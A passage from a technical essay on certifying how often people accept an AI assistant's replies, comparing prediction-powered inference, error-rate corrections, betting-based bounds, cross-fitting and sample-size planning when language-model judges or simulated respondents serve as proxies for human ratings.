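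Another limitation, which Arawjo points out, is that simulated users don't improve the estimate if they all see the same product and answer without any information about individual participants. Their predictions are then identical, so the correction returns the human average. The running case is less vulnerable because the replies differ. Even without information about the rater, a proxy can help if it can tell good replies from bad ones.

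### Correcting by the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists have a different correction for imperfect tests, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language-model judges. Sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that the judge says yes when a person does. Specificity, q₀, is the probability that it says no when a person does. The judge's acceptance rate P then depends on average acceptance A as

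P = q₁A + (1 − q₀)(1 − A), so A = (P + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the 200 judgments, sensitivity is 160/168, or 0.952, and specificity is 12/32, or 0.375. With P = 0.91, the formula gives 0.285/0.327, or 0.871. When the uncertainty in both rates is included, the standard error is about 0.055, more than twice that of the human average, and the lower bound falls to 0.780.

The method does so badly here because the denominator is small. When the labelled cases are a random sample, the formula gives the same estimate as PPI with λ = 1/(q₀ + q₁ − 1). In the table that weight is 3.05, while the best weight is 0.49. A one-point difference between the pool and the labelled sample, which may be chance, therefore moves the estimate by three points. Lee and colleagues work out when their method is more precise than a plain average of the same number of human judgments. For a system with 80% acceptance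 and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both have to exceed about 89%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

In return, the method allows some freedom in choosing the labelled cases. Take the judge from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, which accepts 81.25% of replies when people accept 75%. Suppose the developer measures the judge's errors on a labelled set in which people accept only half the replies. Ordinary PPI would subtract the judge's 17.5-point overestimate on that set and give an estimate of 63.8%, while tuned PPI would give 58.6%. The formula based on error rates produces the correct 75%.

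This works only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets of cases. Lee and colleagues consider that realistic when the judge and its prompt stay the same, but they also assume that people agree on the right label or settle their differences by a fixed rule. People differ on what they accept, so the error rates can change even when the judge does not. Suppose 90% of adults would accept one kind of reply and 30% would accept another, and the judge accepts every reply of the first kind and rejects every reply of the second. In a labelled sample with 80% of the first kind, people accept 78%, the judge's sensitivity is 0.923 and its specificity is 0.636. If the stream of replies later splits evenly between the two kinds, true acceptance is 60%. The error-rate formula gives 24% and ordinary PPI gives 48%. Tuned PPI happens to give exactly 60%, because the share of people who accept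 the replies the judge accepts stayed constant, as did the share who accept the replies it rejects.

Neither correction is robust to every kind of change. If the developer draws the labelled sample at random from the same stream, they do not have to guess which probabilities will stay constant, and tuned PPI is the more precise choice.

A third approach estimates the acceptance rate and the judge's two error rates together by maximum likelihood. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* adds limits on those error rates, taken from 75% credible intervals in the labelled data. In its experiments, this reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that do not divide the cases into groups. The limits reduce variance but can introduce bias. That trade-off is sensible for tracking a system during development but harder to justify for a certificate, because even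 a small upward bias near the threshold can push the rate of false certificates above α.

### Correcting without human ratings

Several methods are meant to remove a judge's bias without asking people anything. This seems difficult given the formula for P above, because there are three unknowns and only one observed number, the judge's acceptance rate. Comparing pairs of replies reveals, for example, that the judge prefers longer ones, which might seem to provide more information.

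Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that it does not. They start from the Bradley–Terry model and add a bias term. Each reply i has a quality θᵢ and a feature xᵢ, which is 1 for an elaborate reply and 0 for a terse one. The log-odds that the judge prefers reply a to reply b are

θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ,

where c is the judge's bias towards elaboration and κ (unrelated to Cohen's) is its preference for whichever reply comes first. Now add any number δ to the quality of every elaborate reply and subtract δ from c. All the predicted preferences stay the same. A judge with no bias looking at elaborate replies that are better by one unit behaves exactly like a judge with a bias of one unit looking at replies of equal quality.

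More comparisons cannot determine c. Xu and colleagues collected up to 6,320 comparisons per set of replies from four models, and varying c did not change the fit in any of the 48 sets. When software reports a "debiased" score from such data, its prior has determined the value of c, typically by assuming that quality and elaboration are unrelated. That assumption held in the researchers' artificial test, where the correction improved the selection of the best replies for five inexpensive judges. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries were better, and the correction made the selection worse.

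Some biases are easier to measure. A reply's position doesn't affect its quality, so showing each pair in both orders reveals κ without any human ratings. Xu and colleagues extend this idea to elaboration by writing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and assuming that the two have equal quality, which lets them measure c. For acceptance, though, this means assuming that people accept both versions equally often. Adults might accept an elaborate explanation of their legal rights more often than a terse one, and we can only find out by asking them.

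Their other solution is to apply the correction only if it agrees with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more labels, this check never wrongly applied the correction in 6,000 trials per label budget, but those trials came from only 60 sets of replies, so the true error rate per set could be as high as 6%. The method is useful for ranking replies and relies on human judgments or another model's. It doesn't measure the level of acceptance, because pairwise comparisons only show which replies are preferred over others.

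Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) claim more in the title of *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* than in their definitions. Their method measures how much a judge's scores move under irrelevant changes, such as reformatting a response. It then shrinks the scores towards a central value and adds random noise, so that such changes rarely move the scores by more than a chosen amount. They compare the judge with its own verdict without the unwanted influence, which they describe as "not necessarily correct". A judge that accepts every reply would pass this test perfectly, because reformatting never changes its scores, but it would report 100% acceptance for the assistant whose true figure is 84.4%.

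## Making the corrected estimate hold at the actual sample size

In the example with 200 judgments, tuned PPI raised the lower bound from 0.797 to 0.806, just enough for a certificate at 0.80. Both bounds rely on the central limit theorem, so their coverage is approximate. The system no longer passes if we use a bound whose coverage is guaranteed with 200 judgments. The normal approximation is only slightly wrong at this sample size, so the system fails mainly because guaranteed bounds are more conservative.

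### When the normal approximation fails

The approximation is worst when acceptance is close to 100% and the proxy rarely errs. Suppose the threshold is 95%, people accept 94% of replies, and the proxy accepts 97% because in 3% of cases it accepts a reply that the person rejects. The developer collects 50 human judgments. The probability that this sample contains none of the proxy's errors is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%. In that case, the proxy's measured error and its variance are both zero, and ordinary PPI gives an estimate of 97% with almost no uncertainty. The developer then issues a false certificate, so the rate of false certificates is at least 22% instead of 5%. With 100 judgments, the probability of seeing no errors falls to about 5%.

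At an 80% threshold, the problem is milder. With 200 human judgments and no proxy, the error rate is about 6%, the same as with 300.

### Choosing λ on the same judgments

Tuned PPI has a further problem, because the developer uses the same judgments to estimate λ and to compute the corrected average. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out the resulting bias for a very large pool. For a proxy that answers only yes or no, their formula simplifies to

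bias = λ*(2μ − 1)/n,

where μ is the share of replies that the proxy accepts. The bias is upward whenever the proxy accepts more than half of the replies and tends to agree with people, which is the usual situation for a system seeking a certificate. If λ* is 0.5 and μ is 0.91, the estimate is about 0.2 points too high with 200 judgments and 2 points too high with 20.

It arises because the estimated λ varies along with the sample. When the labelled sample happens to contain many replies that the proxy rejects, the correction is upward and the estimated λ tends to be large. When it contains few, the correction is downward and λ tends to be small, so the upward corrections outweigh the downward ones. (The formula assumes that the proxy's variance comes from the pool. For a yes-or-no proxy, taking it from the labelled sample, as in the calculation that gave λ = 0.49, removes the bias except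 in rare samples where the proxy gives every reply the same rating.)

The intervals are also too narrow, however the developer computes the variance. The usual standard error treats λ as if it had been fixed beforehand. Mani and colleagues show that the estimated variance then becomes

(1/n) · [estimated Var(Y) − (estimated Cov(Y, f))²/Var(f)],

which is smaller than the estimate for human judgments alone unless the estimated covariance is exactly zero. Even a proxy that answers at random will show some covariance with 200 human judgments by chance, so it will appear to add precision when it really adds noise.

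In an experiment with data from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labels, the intervals from same-data tuning contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. The estimates were good, and on average slightly closer to the truth than those from the repaired version described next. Same-data tuning is therefore acceptable for tracking a system during development, but its intervals are a poor basis for a certificate when labels are scarce.

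Cross-fitting fixes this by applying the idea of cross-prediction to λ. The developer estimates λ on 100 of the 200 judgments and uses it to correct the average of the other 100, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This makes the estimate unbiased at any sample size. In the AlphaFold experiments, cross-fitted intervals widened enough to match the coverage of intervals from labels alone, even after the researchers added noise to the predictions. The drawback is that each λ comes from half the data. If the proxy is useless, cross-fitting multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2), an increase of 11% with 20 judgments and 1% with 200.

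Cross-fitting removes the bias, but the interval around the estimate still depends on the normal approximation. A guarantee at the actual sample size needs a bound that doesn't rely on that approximation.

### Bounding the proxy's average and its error separately

Angelopoulos and colleagues give an algorithm for such a bound in the appendix of the original PPI paper. It needs only independent cases, a proxy fixed in advance, and ratings that lie within known limits, here 0 and 1. For a one-sided certificate it works as follows:

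1. Divide the error rate α into two parts, δ for the labelled sample and α − δ for the pool.
2. Compute a lower bound for the proxy's long-run average from the pool, valid with probability at least 1 − (α − δ).
3. Compute an upper bound for the proxy's average error, f − Y, from the labelled sample, valid with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Subtract the second bound from the first.

The result can exceed the true acceptance rate only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. The probability of that is at most the sum of their error rates, δ + (α − δ) = α, as in the Bonferroni method. Because the pool is large, a small part of α is enough for the bound on its average.

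Steps 2 and 3 require a bound for an average that is valid at any sample size. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent values all lie in an interval of width R, their average exceeds the true mean by more than

R · √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

with probability at most α. For 200 yes-or-no judgments, R is 1 and the margin is 0.087. The lower bound from human judgments alone is therefore 0.840 − 0.087 = 0.753.

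For ordinary PPI the margin is twice as wide, because f − Y ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the pool has 100,000 cases and the developer splits α = 5% into 0.5% for the pool and 4.5% for the labelled sample. The proxy's long-run average is then at least 0.905, its average error is at most 0.06 + 0.176 = 0.236, and the lower bound for acceptance is 0.669. Weighting the proxy by λ = 0.49, fixed before the developer sees the judgments, reduces the range from 2 to 1.49 and raises the bound to 0.711. Using the whole 5% for the labelled sample would give 0.716, so splitting α lowers the bound by only about 0.005.

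The developer can avoid splitting α by certifying only the cases in the pool and randomly choosing which of them to label. The proxy's average on the pool is then known, so all of α can go to bounding the proxy's error. But the certificate does not cover future replies.

Hoeffding's inequality gives such low bounds because it uses only the range of the values. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) explains that it in effect assumes the largest possible variance, which for yes-or-no judgments means that people accept half the replies. This assumption wastes the most data when acceptance is high. Certifying a 95% threshold takes 600 acceptances out of 600 with Hoeffding's inequality, but only 59 out of 59 with the unanimity rule.

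Estimating the variance from the data may not help in a small sample. Maurer and Pontil's bound uses part of α to estimate the variance and includes an extra term that lowers the bound by about four percentage points with 200 judgments. For the human judgments alone, it gives a lower bound of 0.726, compared with 0.753 from Hoeffding's inequality.

### Betting against a candidate acceptance rate

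Better bounds come from treating the test as a gambling game, an approach that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed for averages of bounded values. Suppose someone claims that average acceptance is m. The developer starts with one unit of money and bets that acceptance is higher. After each judgment Y, its wealth is multiplied by

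1 + b(Y − m),

where b is the size of the bet. With m = 0.80 and b = 0.4, an acceptance multiplies wealth by 1.08 and a rejection multiplies it by 0.68. If people really accept 80% of replies, the average multiplier is 0.80 × 1.08 + 0.20 × 0.68, which is exactly 1, so the game is fair. If they accept fewer, the developer loses money on average.

In a fair game that starts with one unit, expected wealth stays at one. The probability of finishing with 20 units or more is therefore at most 1/20, since otherwise those outcomes alone would push the average above one. A developer who reaches 20 units has either had luck that occurs at most 5% of the time or been betting against a false claim, and so can reject m with an error rate of at most 5%. The lower bound for acceptance is the value below which the developer rejects every candidate.

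On the 168 acceptances and 32 rejections, a developer who bets 0.4 each time ends with 1.8 units against the candidate 0.80 and just over 20 against 0.77, so the lower bound is 0.770. The size of the bet affects how high the bound is but not whether it is valid, as long as the developer chooses each bet before seeing the judgment it applies to and never stakes more than it has. If the developer stakes everything each time (b = 1/m), an acceptance multiplies its wealth by 1/m and a rejection leaves it with nothing. It then reaches 20 units only if everyone accepts and mⁿ ≤ 0.05, which is the unanimity rule.

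The same game works with a proxy if the developer bets on corrected judgments. When the proxy's long-run average is 0.91, the corrected judgment is Y + λ(0.91 − f), whose expected value is average acceptance. With λ = 0.49, it equals 0.96 if the person and the proxy both accept, −0.04 if only the proxy accepts, 1.45 if only the person accepts, and 0.45 if both reject. Betting against the candidate 0.80 on the 200 corrected judgments turns one unit into 4.2, compared with 1.8 on the human judgments alone. The proxy adds evidence, but 4.2 is still short of the 20 units the developer needs.

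The table recomputes all the 95% lower bounds for a very large pool, with λ and b fixed in advance.

| Method | Human judgments only | Ordinary PPI (λ = 1) | PPI with λ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.797 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Exact binomial | 0.791 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Betting, b = 0.4 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.781 |
| Hoeffding | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.716 |

The corrected estimates pass at 0.80 only under the normal approximation. Among the bounds that hold at the actual sample size, the highest is the exact binomial bound, which ignores the proxy. Corrected judgments take four values with unknown probabilities instead of just yes or no, so a bound that allows for every possibility is lower. A proxy would have to reduce the standard deviation of the judgments by roughly a third to make up for this, but the one in this example reduces it by 8%.

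The disadvantage may shrink as betting methods improve. In large samples, the older betting bounds lie about 2.45 standard errors below the estimate, while the normal bound lies 1.645 below. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) presents a strategy whose bound approaches the normal bound as the sample grows and whose guarantee holds at every sample size. The developer sets the number of judgments in advance, and the strategy bets a larger share of its wealth when that wealth is far from its target or few judgments remain. In the paper's simulations, interval widths quickly approached those of the normal approximation. The table of 200 judgments is not enough to calculate this method's bound, because the bets depend on the order of the judgments.

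The variant with the narrowest intervals in those simulations also draws a random number to set the final target. This is awkward for a certificate because two developers with identical data could reach different decisions, and one who failed could be tempted to draw again.

Until someone tests these newer bounds on acceptance data, a developer with a moderately good proxy and 200 judgments has two defensible options. It can report the exact bound from human judgments and decline to issue the certificate, or it can use the corrected normal bound with cross-fitting and state that the bound's error rate is approximate. In this example, a certificate could not truthfully claim a finite-sample guarantee.

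### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A developer who narrowly fails at 200 judgments will want to collect more and test again. With ordinary bounds, retesting raises the error rate. If a system is exactly at the threshold, testing at 200 judgments and again at 400 falsely certifies it about 8% of the time, and testing at five evenly spaced points does so about 13% of the time.

In the betting game, the developer can check its wealth after every judgment and issue the certificate as soon as its wealth against 0.80 reaches 20. If the claim is true, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the game runs. This is Ville's inequality, and the intuition is that a gambler in a fair game can't gain an advantage by choosing when to leave.

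For the system in the invented table, whose true average is 84.4%, the best constant bet against 0.80 is 0.275. With that bet, wealth reaches 20 after about 470 human judgments on average. This compares well with the earlier fixed plan, which needed roughly 500 judgments for an 80% chance of a certificate, because with this bet the developer eventually gets one. But some runs take much longer than average, and since the developer can't know the best bet in advance, in practice they would adjust it as judgments arrive.

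Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, added a proxy to this kind of test. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim under test is true, and the gambler's wealth is one example. As replies arrive, the proxy rates every one, and a weighted coin decides which ones a person will judge. Let π be the probability that a person judges a reply, and let e(Y) = 1 + b(Y − 0.80) be the usual multiplier. If no person judges the reply, the developer multiplies its wealth by e(f), using the proxy's rating. If a person does, it multiplies by

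[e(Y) − (1 − π)e(f)]/π.

With π = 10% and b = 0.05, a reply that the proxy accepts multiplies wealth by 1.01 if nobody checks it and by 0.51 if a person checks and rejects it. If people would reject the reply, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.01 + 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.96, exactly what human judgment of every such reply would give. The occasional large losses offset the many small gains from the proxy's mistake.

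This limits how few judgments the developer can collect. If π is too small for the size of the bet, one disagreement could make wealth negative, and the guarantee would no longer apply. At a threshold of 0.80, checking 1% of replies limits b to about 0.01, so wealth grows very slowly.

In return, the developer can validly tune the proxy during the test, as long as each rating uses only earlier judgments. In the example, the developer could replace the proxy's yes with 0.89 and its no with 0.40, the rates at which humans accept the outputs in each group. This has the same effect as setting λ to 0.49. The developer could then update both rates after each judgment.

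Csillag and colleagues tried the method on a model that identifies forest types from land data, checking about 0.5% of its outputs while they gradually corrupted the labels. Their test detected the rise in the error rate much sooner than a test that used only the checked outputs. A test that trusted the proxy without correction raised the alarm even earlier, before the error rate had crossed the limit. In certifying acceptance, the equivalent mistake would be to issue a certificate too soon.

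The guarantee covers one continuous game. A developer who loses most of its wealth cannot discard the judgments collected so far and start again with a fresh unit of wealth, because two independent attempts at the 5% level can produce a false certificate almost 10% of the time. The developer should specify in the written plan when the game begins and how it will choose its bets, and should keep a record of every judgment, including those from abandoned attempts.

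## Deciding whether the proxy saves human ratings

Correction makes the estimate valid even with a poor proxy, but a poor proxy saves no human ratings. The proxy in the 200-judgment table agreed with people 86% of the time and was worth only 38 extra judgments. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between human and proxy ratings.

### The ceiling

With a very large pool and the best λ, a corrected judgment has variance Var(Y) − Cov(Y, f)²/Var(f), which equals (1 − ρ²)·Var(Y), where ρ is the correlation between Y and f. So n human judgments with the proxy give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) without it. In the 200-judgment table, ρ² is 0.044²/(0.1344 × 0.09), or 0.16, so the 200 judgments would be as precise as 200/0.84, or about 238, without the proxy.

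| ρ | ρ², the share of judgments saved | What 300 judgments are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 313 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 357 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 469 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 600 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 833 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1,579 |

A more sophisticated estimator cannot beat this ceiling if the developer picks the labelled cases at random. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) point out in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that 1 − ρ² is the lowest variance factor any asymptotically unbiased estimator can reach with a given proxy. If the proxy gives a score instead of a yes or no, the developer may need to convert each score into the share of people who accept cases with that score to reach this limit. ρ is then the correlation between the human ratings and the converted scores.

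With n human judgments and a limited pool of N proxy ratings, the saving falls from ρ² to ρ² · N/(n + N). A pool ten times the size of the labelled sample achieves 91% of the possible saving, and one twenty times the size achieves 95%, so with 300 human judgments there is little point in collecting more than about 6,000 proxy ratings.

### The correlation depends on the claim

For average acceptance, a proxy can use differences between replies as well as differences between raters. A proxy that knew the exact acceptance rate of each kind of reply in the invented table would explain 8.8% of the variance in individual judgments, making 300 judgments worth 329. If it also knew the acceptance rate of each age group for each kind of reply, ρ² would be 0.119 and the 300 judgments would be worth 341. The remaining variation is disagreement among people of the same age group about replies of the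 same kind, and this proxy has no information about it. (The proxy in the 200-judgment table does better, at 0.16, so it must pick up finer differences.)

The proxy has to report these rates as probabilities, because a proxy that gave only the majority answer would output "yes" for every reply in the table and save no human ratings.

A claim about one output concerns a fixed reply, so a judge that looks only at the reply gives everyone the same rating and saves no human ratings. To help, the proxy must predict which people will accept the output. Suppose two equally large groups accept it at rates of 70% and 90%. Overall acceptance is 80%, so the variance of the judgments is 0.16, and the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Even a proxy given each person's group and both acceptance rates would have a ρ² of only 0.0625, which helps as much as collecting less than 7% more human judgments.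 If one group accepted unanimously and the other at 60%, ρ² would still be only 0.25. In most of the studies described earlier, simulated respondents predict individuals too poorly to come near these limits.

A proxy's scores also correlate less with human ratings when comparing two systems than when rating one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studied automatic scores for machine translation on six datasets with human ratings. Averaged over systems and scoring methods, the correlation with human scores was between 0.27 and 0.43 for a single system, depending on the dataset, and between 0.17 and 0.25 for the difference between two systems' scores on the same text. A developer who has measured ρ for average acceptance therefore can't assume the same saving when testing whether a new version of the assistant is more acceptable than the old one. The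 developer should still show people both versions' replies to the same requests where possible, because using different texts for each system increased the variance of the corrected comparison by 11 to 167% on average.

### When the human sample is too small

The ceiling assumes that the developer knows the best λ. Estimating λ adds noise, which can outweigh the benefit of a weak proxy. Mani and colleagues worked out the break-even point for normally distributed ratings and a very large pool. Tuned PPI beats the human average only if the correlation, ignoring its sign, exceeds

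1/√(n − 2), or 1/√(n/2 − 2) with cross-fitting.

With 20 judgments, ρ must be above 0.24, or 0.35 with cross-fitting, for the proxy to save human ratings. With 100, the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.14, and with 300 they are 0.06 and 0.08. These thresholds are easy to meet at the sample sizes a certificate needs, but a proxy that barely exceeds them saves almost no ratings.

With yes-or-no ratings, a proxy can need more human judgments to break even than normal theory predicts. Mani and colleagues also give an exact variance for cross-fitted estimates that holds for any distribution. In the 200-judgment table, ρ is 0.40, which is above the normal-theory threshold for 20 judgments. But under the exact formula, the corrected average from 20 judgments is only as precise as an average of 16 judgments without a proxy. This proxy breaks even at about 50 judgments. With 200, cross-fitting adds the equivalent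 of 27 judgments, compared with a ceiling of 38. The shortfall arises because the proxy rarely answers no, so a small sample contains few of the cases that show how informative its verdicts are.

Small samples also make false certificates more likely. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 labelled cases, the corrected test had a false-positive rate of 7 to 12% instead of the intended 5%. When the researchers gave the test the true variances and covariance, the rate was 4 to 5%, so most of the excess came from estimating those values.

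A developer who wants a finite-sample guarantee needs a much better proxy. In the example with 200 judgments, the proxy had to cut the standard deviation by roughly a third when using the betting bound, which corresponds to a ρ² of about 0.55.

### Judges that are no better than the system

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the new model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. Mani and colleagues note that this limit is optimistic because it assumes the evaluator knows exactly the best weight to give the judge. Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in their experiments.

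A short calculation shows where the half comes from when a judge marks answers as right or wrong. Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly, with p above one half, and the judge's verdicts are also correct at most a share p of the time. The most informative judge of this kind makes all its mistakes in one direction, by rejecting correct answers. Its ρ² is then

1 − 1/(2p),

which is 0.375 when p is 0.80 and stays below 0.5 however good the model is. (This leaves out judges that are reliably wrong, since reversing their verdicts would make them accurate.)

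The theorem's premise is about accuracy, which assumes one correct answer, but the calculation uses only how often two yes-or-no ratings match. It therefore also works for acceptance if Y is a random adult's judgment and p is average acceptance. The premise is then that the proxy matches people's judgments no more often than always answering yes would. The proxy in the 200-judgment table matched 86% of judgments, and always answering yes would have matched 84%. Because the proxy did slightly better, the premise does not hold, and the theorem does not rule out larger savings in human ratings.

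Disagreement among raters sets a stricter limit here. In the invented table, a proxy given each age group's exact acceptance rates saves 12% of judgments. A more capable language model would not save more unless it also had more information about the replies or the people. The limit is much higher where nearly all adults agree about each reply, accepting some and rejecting others. There, a judge that can distinguish the accepted replies from the rejected ones could save more than half of the judgments.

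### Savings with simulated survey respondents

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, measured how much simulated survey respondents reduce the number of human responses needed. They used Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o mini, all small models by current standards, and estimated three averages. The first was daily energy intake, from a survey that asked about 8,500 Americans to list what they had eaten in the previous 24 hours. The other two were average answers to Pew questions, with 691 and 643 respondents. One question asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents', and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions.

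The researchers simulated answers in four ways. In two, they prompted the model with demographic facts, either alone or with a description of the person that another model had written from that person's earlier answers. In the other two, they fine-tuned the model, either on earlier answers from the same survey or on SubPOP, the dataset by Suh and colleagues. They then corrected each set of simulated answers with 100 human answers. The table shows the results averaged over the three targets. Error is the gap between the estimate and the full survey's average, as a percentage of that average.

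| Simulation method | Error, uncorrected | Error, λ = 1 | Error, tuned λ | Change in effective sample size, λ = 1 | Change in effective sample size, tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | −37% | +1.7% |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | −43% | +1.6% |
| Demographic prompt | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | −32% | +4.5% |
| Prompt with personal description | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | −36% | +6.9% |

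(The last column averages the paper's results for the three targets. The paper's own averages for the second and third methods are slightly lower, at 1.3% and 4.0%.)

The abstract summarizes these results a little differently. It gives the bias of uncorrected simulation as 24 to 86%, but the 24% comes from a baseline that used no language model. It also says that correction reduces bias below 5%, although one of the four averages is 5.4% and the worst result for a single target is 7.7%. Its gain of "up to 14%" is the average over models for the diet survey with personal descriptions, where the best single model, Mistral, gained 25.7%.

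With the simulated answers at full weight (λ = 1), the 100 human answers gave only as much precision as about 57 to 68 would have given alone. The errors of 7 to 19% in the λ = 1 column are probably mostly noise, because ordinary PPI is unbiased. The tuned weights averaged only about 0.15 for the diet survey, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court.

The smallest gains may not be real, because Krsteski and colleagues chose λ from the same 100 answers they used for the correction. This gives even a useless proxy an apparent gain of about 1%, and several of their results are close to that. Even a 14% gain corresponds to a ρ² of only 0.12 and would make our developer's 300 judgments as informative as about 342.

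The diet survey also shows that a developer who chooses the proxy with the most accurate average can end up with the less useful one. Fine-tuning on the same survey gave an uncorrected error of 7%, but a gain of only 2.8% after correction. Prompts with personal descriptions had an uncorrected error of 82%, but gained 14% after correction.

In a separate experiment on the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when they used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Using 80% for fine-tuning gave the largest efficiency gains, but with more error and much more uncertainty. They recommend using most human answers, typically 60 to 80%, for correction.

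For a certificate, the developer should compare any such split with using all n judgments to estimate acceptance directly. If it uses a share φ of them for training, the rest are worth (1 − φ)n/(1 − ρ²) direct judgments, which exceeds n only when ρ² is greater than φ. Using 20% for fine-tuning therefore helps only if the resulting proxy has a ρ² above 0.20. If the developer already has a proxy with a ρ² of 0.16, fine-tuning must raise it above about 0.33 to do better than using that proxy unchanged. Cross-prediction reduces the loss of judgments to training, and fine-tuning on old survey data requires no new judgments.

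### Planning the sample

A developer can use ρ² to work out how many judgments to buy. Let Δ be the distance between the expected acceptance rate and the threshold. For a one-sided test with a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of passing, the normal approximation gives

n ≈ (1 − ρ²) · Var(Y) · (2.487/Δ)²

when the pool is large. For the system in the invented table, Δ is 0.044 and Var(Y) is 0.132, so the developer needs 421 judgments without a proxy and 354 with a ρ² of 0.16. (The exact binomial rule needs roughly 500 without a proxy, so part of the apparent saving comes from accepting an approximate error rate.) For 300 judgments to be enough, ρ² would have to be about 0.29. No proxy that knows only the kind of reply and the rater's age group can reach that for this system, so the developer needs a larger budget, a lower threshold or a better assistant.

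Chen, Guo and Li provide software for these calculations, including the case of a small pool. They also show how to find ρ² from a judge's published error rates. In the notation of the error-rate correction, where A is average acceptance, P is the judge's acceptance rate, and q₁ and q₀ are its sensitivity and specificity,

ρ² = A(1 − A)(q₁ + q₀ − 1)² / [P(1 − P)].

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ρ² of 0.48 when people accept 84.4% of replies. When they accept 98%, its ρ² falls to 0.12 because most of its rejections are mistakes. Proxies therefore save the fewest human ratings for systems that almost everyone accepts, where the strictest thresholds apply.

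Chen, Guo and Li found the same problem in a test on skin images, only 1.8% of which showed melanoma. Their best model gave a randomly chosen image with melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it 83% of the time. Yet its ρ² was below 0.05, and it reduced the planned number of labels only from 1,334 to 1,296. For estimating average blood pressure, models with a ρ² of 0.22 to 0.26 reduced the number of labels from 187 to between 142 and 149.

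Published error rates may have been measured on different replies or with different raters, so a pilot is a better guide, but a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If 50 pilot judgments show a correlation of 0.40, the 95% interval for the squared correlation, ρ², runs from about 0.02 to 0.37. Planning for a value near the lower end would be prudent.

A developer choosing among several proxies should pick the one with the highest ρ², not the one whose average is closest to the human average. Gao and colleagues use this idea to score automatic metrics with the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. For each pair of systems, they calculate the correlation between human and automatic score differences, square it, and average the results over all pairs. A ratio of 0.4 means that the metric saves about 40% of human ratings on average. Ranking metrics by this ratio gave substantially different results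 from ranking them by how well they reproduce the human ranking of systems. Uncorrected 95% intervals from one language-model judge, GEMBA, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

To certify acceptance, the developer would calculate ρ² for each proxy on the pilot judgments. The final correction then needs fresh judgments or an automatic form of cross-prediction, as it does when choosing among prompts.

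### Asking people where the proxy is unsure

The 1 − ρ² ceiling applies when the developer chooses cases for human judgment at random. The developer can do better by asking people more often about cases where the proxy is unreliable. Krsteski and colleagues suggest that such adaptive methods could bring larger gains than the simple corrections they tested, and cite confidence-driven inference by Gligorić and co-authors as an example.

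Let g be the proxy's predicted probability that a person accepts, and let π be the probability that the developer asks a person about a case. Each case in the pool contributes g if nobody judges it, and

g + (Y − g)/π

if somebody does. As in the betting test with a proxy, dividing by π makes up for the cases that nobody judges. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any choice of π above zero, provided that the developer fixes g and π before seeing the judgment. The variance is lowest when π is proportional to the typical size of the proxy's error on that kind of case.

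This hardly helps with the proxy in the 200-judgment table. People accept 89% of the replies it accepts and 40% of those it rejects, so both groups contain a lot of disagreement. Under the best plan, people rate 30 of the rejected replies instead of 20, which raises the effective sample size from 238 to 244.

The gain is much larger if the proxy can identify replies that nearly everyone accepts. Suppose people accept 99% of one half of the replies and 70% of the other half, and the proxy knows which half each reply belongs to. Its ρ² is again 0.16, so 200 randomly chosen judgments are worth 238. But if the developer collects 36 judgments on the first half and 164 on the second, the same number of judgments is worth about 337. Fixing the number of judgments in each group like this is called stratified sampling.

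This plan relies on the proxy being right about where people agree. If people accept only 90% of the supposedly safe half, the estimate remains unbiased, but the 200 judgments are worth only about 168, fewer than if the developer had ignored the proxy. A cautious developer could choose half the cases at random and the other half by the proxy's uncertainty, which would put about 68 of the judgments on the safe half. The 200 judgments would then be worth about 302 if the proxy is right and 220 if people accept only 90% of the safe half.

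## Certifying single outputs with conformal calibration

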